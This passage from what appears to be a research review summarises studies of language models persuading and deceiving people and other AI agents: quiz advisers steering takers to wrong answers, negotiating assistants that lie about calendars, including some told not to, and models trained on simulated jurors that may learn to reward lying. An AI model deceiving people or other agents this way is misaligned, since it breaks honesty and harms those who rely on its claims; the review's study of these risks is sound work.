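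The reward for lying also depends on which of the listener's responses earns it. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be chance. When the models argued against the theory, the share fell by 24 points on average. A speaker rewarded for listeners' posts would therefore have gained much less from promoting conspiracy theories than one rewarded for their private beliefs. People may want better evidence before they repeat a claim under their own name.

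### Learning to discount a liar

In theory, lying stops benefiting a speaker once listeners learn how that speaker behaves. Most participants in these experiments had too little contact with the model to learn this. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. This measures how long a belief lasts, but it doesn't show how people would respond to the same speaker again.

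In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-option questions. On each question, a partner tried to steer the quiz taker towards either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading. Quiz takers knew only that the partner's input might or might not be helpful.

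People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of answers right. The figure was 82 per cent when Claude steered people towards the right answer and 55 per cent when it steered them towards the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 8 points in each direction. In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, while good advice raised it by only 8.3. Bayesian listeners who knew how the adviser behaved would never lose on average by listening, because they could ignore the advice.

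Quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who went along with Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz. The share who went along with its right answers did not fall significantly. Those who had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less afterwards, 60.5 per cent of the time compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. This may be because they know more and are harder to persuade, but the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference.

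Liu and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. The results suggest that people can begin to discount a misleading model within a single session, at least when they already know enough to recognize its false claims. Ten questions cannot show whether this continues over months with the same assistant, or whether people eventually stop believing its true claims too, as the theory predicts for a speaker who lies too often.

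Teaching people about AI may help them learn to resist its persuasion sooner. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants played the part of a language model in training. The exercise reduced the odds of an AI then persuading them by 42 per cent, although the result only narrowly reached statistical significance. This is evidence of greater resistance to persuasion in general. A listener who discounts true and false claims equally is safer from lies but also learns less from honest speakers.

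### Models as listeners

Language models can also be the audience. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The speaker scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no deal.

| Speaker's instruction | Got its preferred slot | No deal | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
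| Negotiate fairly | 3% | – | – |
| Persuade without lying | 36% | 35% | about 0 |
| Deceive | 70% | 13% | +0.29 |

The attempt at honest persuasion backfired mostly when the listener was Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it lowered the speaker's score in five of six pairings. With the other two listener models, it raised the score in seven of twelve. Claude tended to offer a compromise slot rather than reject the speaker's case outright, but the speaker held out for its first choice and they failed to agree on a meeting. The speaker's refusal to compromise therefore contributed as much to these failures as Claude's resistance did.

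False claims avoided this problem because listeners gave in to them more often, presumably because an assistant cannot easily check another user's diary. The listeners were nearly credulous about such facts. But the comparison with honest persuasion is imperfect, because speakers often lied despite being told not to. In three related tasks where one model had to approve another's work, 57 per cent of the conversations meant to involve only honest persuasion contained a false claim. Deception was also the most effective approach in those tasks.

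### Can simulated listeners stand in for people?

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested language models as jurors on Old Bailey cases. The models saw real evidence in three rounds, with the most incriminating items either first or last. The larger models' beliefs matched a Bayesian calculation moderately well when the pieces of evidence were roughly independent.

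Once all the evidence is in, its order should not affect a Bayesian's verdict. Cheng and colleagues report that every model convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when the prompt told it to follow Bayes' rule. Some of the difference in the early rounds is legitimate, because the two groups of jurors have seen different evidence by then.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with historical verdicts from ten court sessions. They used each session's verdicts to estimate how much weight the court gave to its prior beliefs and to the evidence, then put those estimates in the prompt. The models agreed with the real verdict in 55 to 80 per cent of cases. Agreement might be lower on new cases, because the estimates came from the same sessions the models were tested on.

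The choice of simulated listener affects what a speaker learns. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to present evidence either to Bayesian jurors only or to jurors with a mixture of reasoning styles, then tested them on simulated jurors modelled on the historical courts. A Llama model trained on the mixture raised these jurors' belief in guilt by 0.44, compared with 0.26 for one trained only on Bayesian jurors. A Qwen model benefited similarly from the mixture, while a Mistral model did slightly worse with it.

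These results don't show whether simulated jurors doubt what they hear, because all the evidence in these games is real. A model can apply Bayes' rule well and still be credulous in Sobel's sense.

Simulated changes of mind also depend on the starting belief. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), they were statistically indistinguishable from human ones only when the simulation began with realistic opinions, and the match grew steadily worse as the starting opinions became less realistic. The stubborn juror in the Old Bailey training started from an assigned belief, then began each later round with whatever belief the previous argument had produced.

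That juror probably rewarded lying more than real people would. Removing the penalty for misconduct added roughly 0.22 to 0.31 to its belief in guilt, whereas freedom to lie added only about 0.04 (4 points out of 100) in the conspiracy experiments. The two settings differ considerably, since the juror was told to trust the evidence, while participants had their own reasons to doubt their theories. If the listener accounts for even part of the gap, a model trained on such jurors will learn to lie where real people would hardly have rewarded it.
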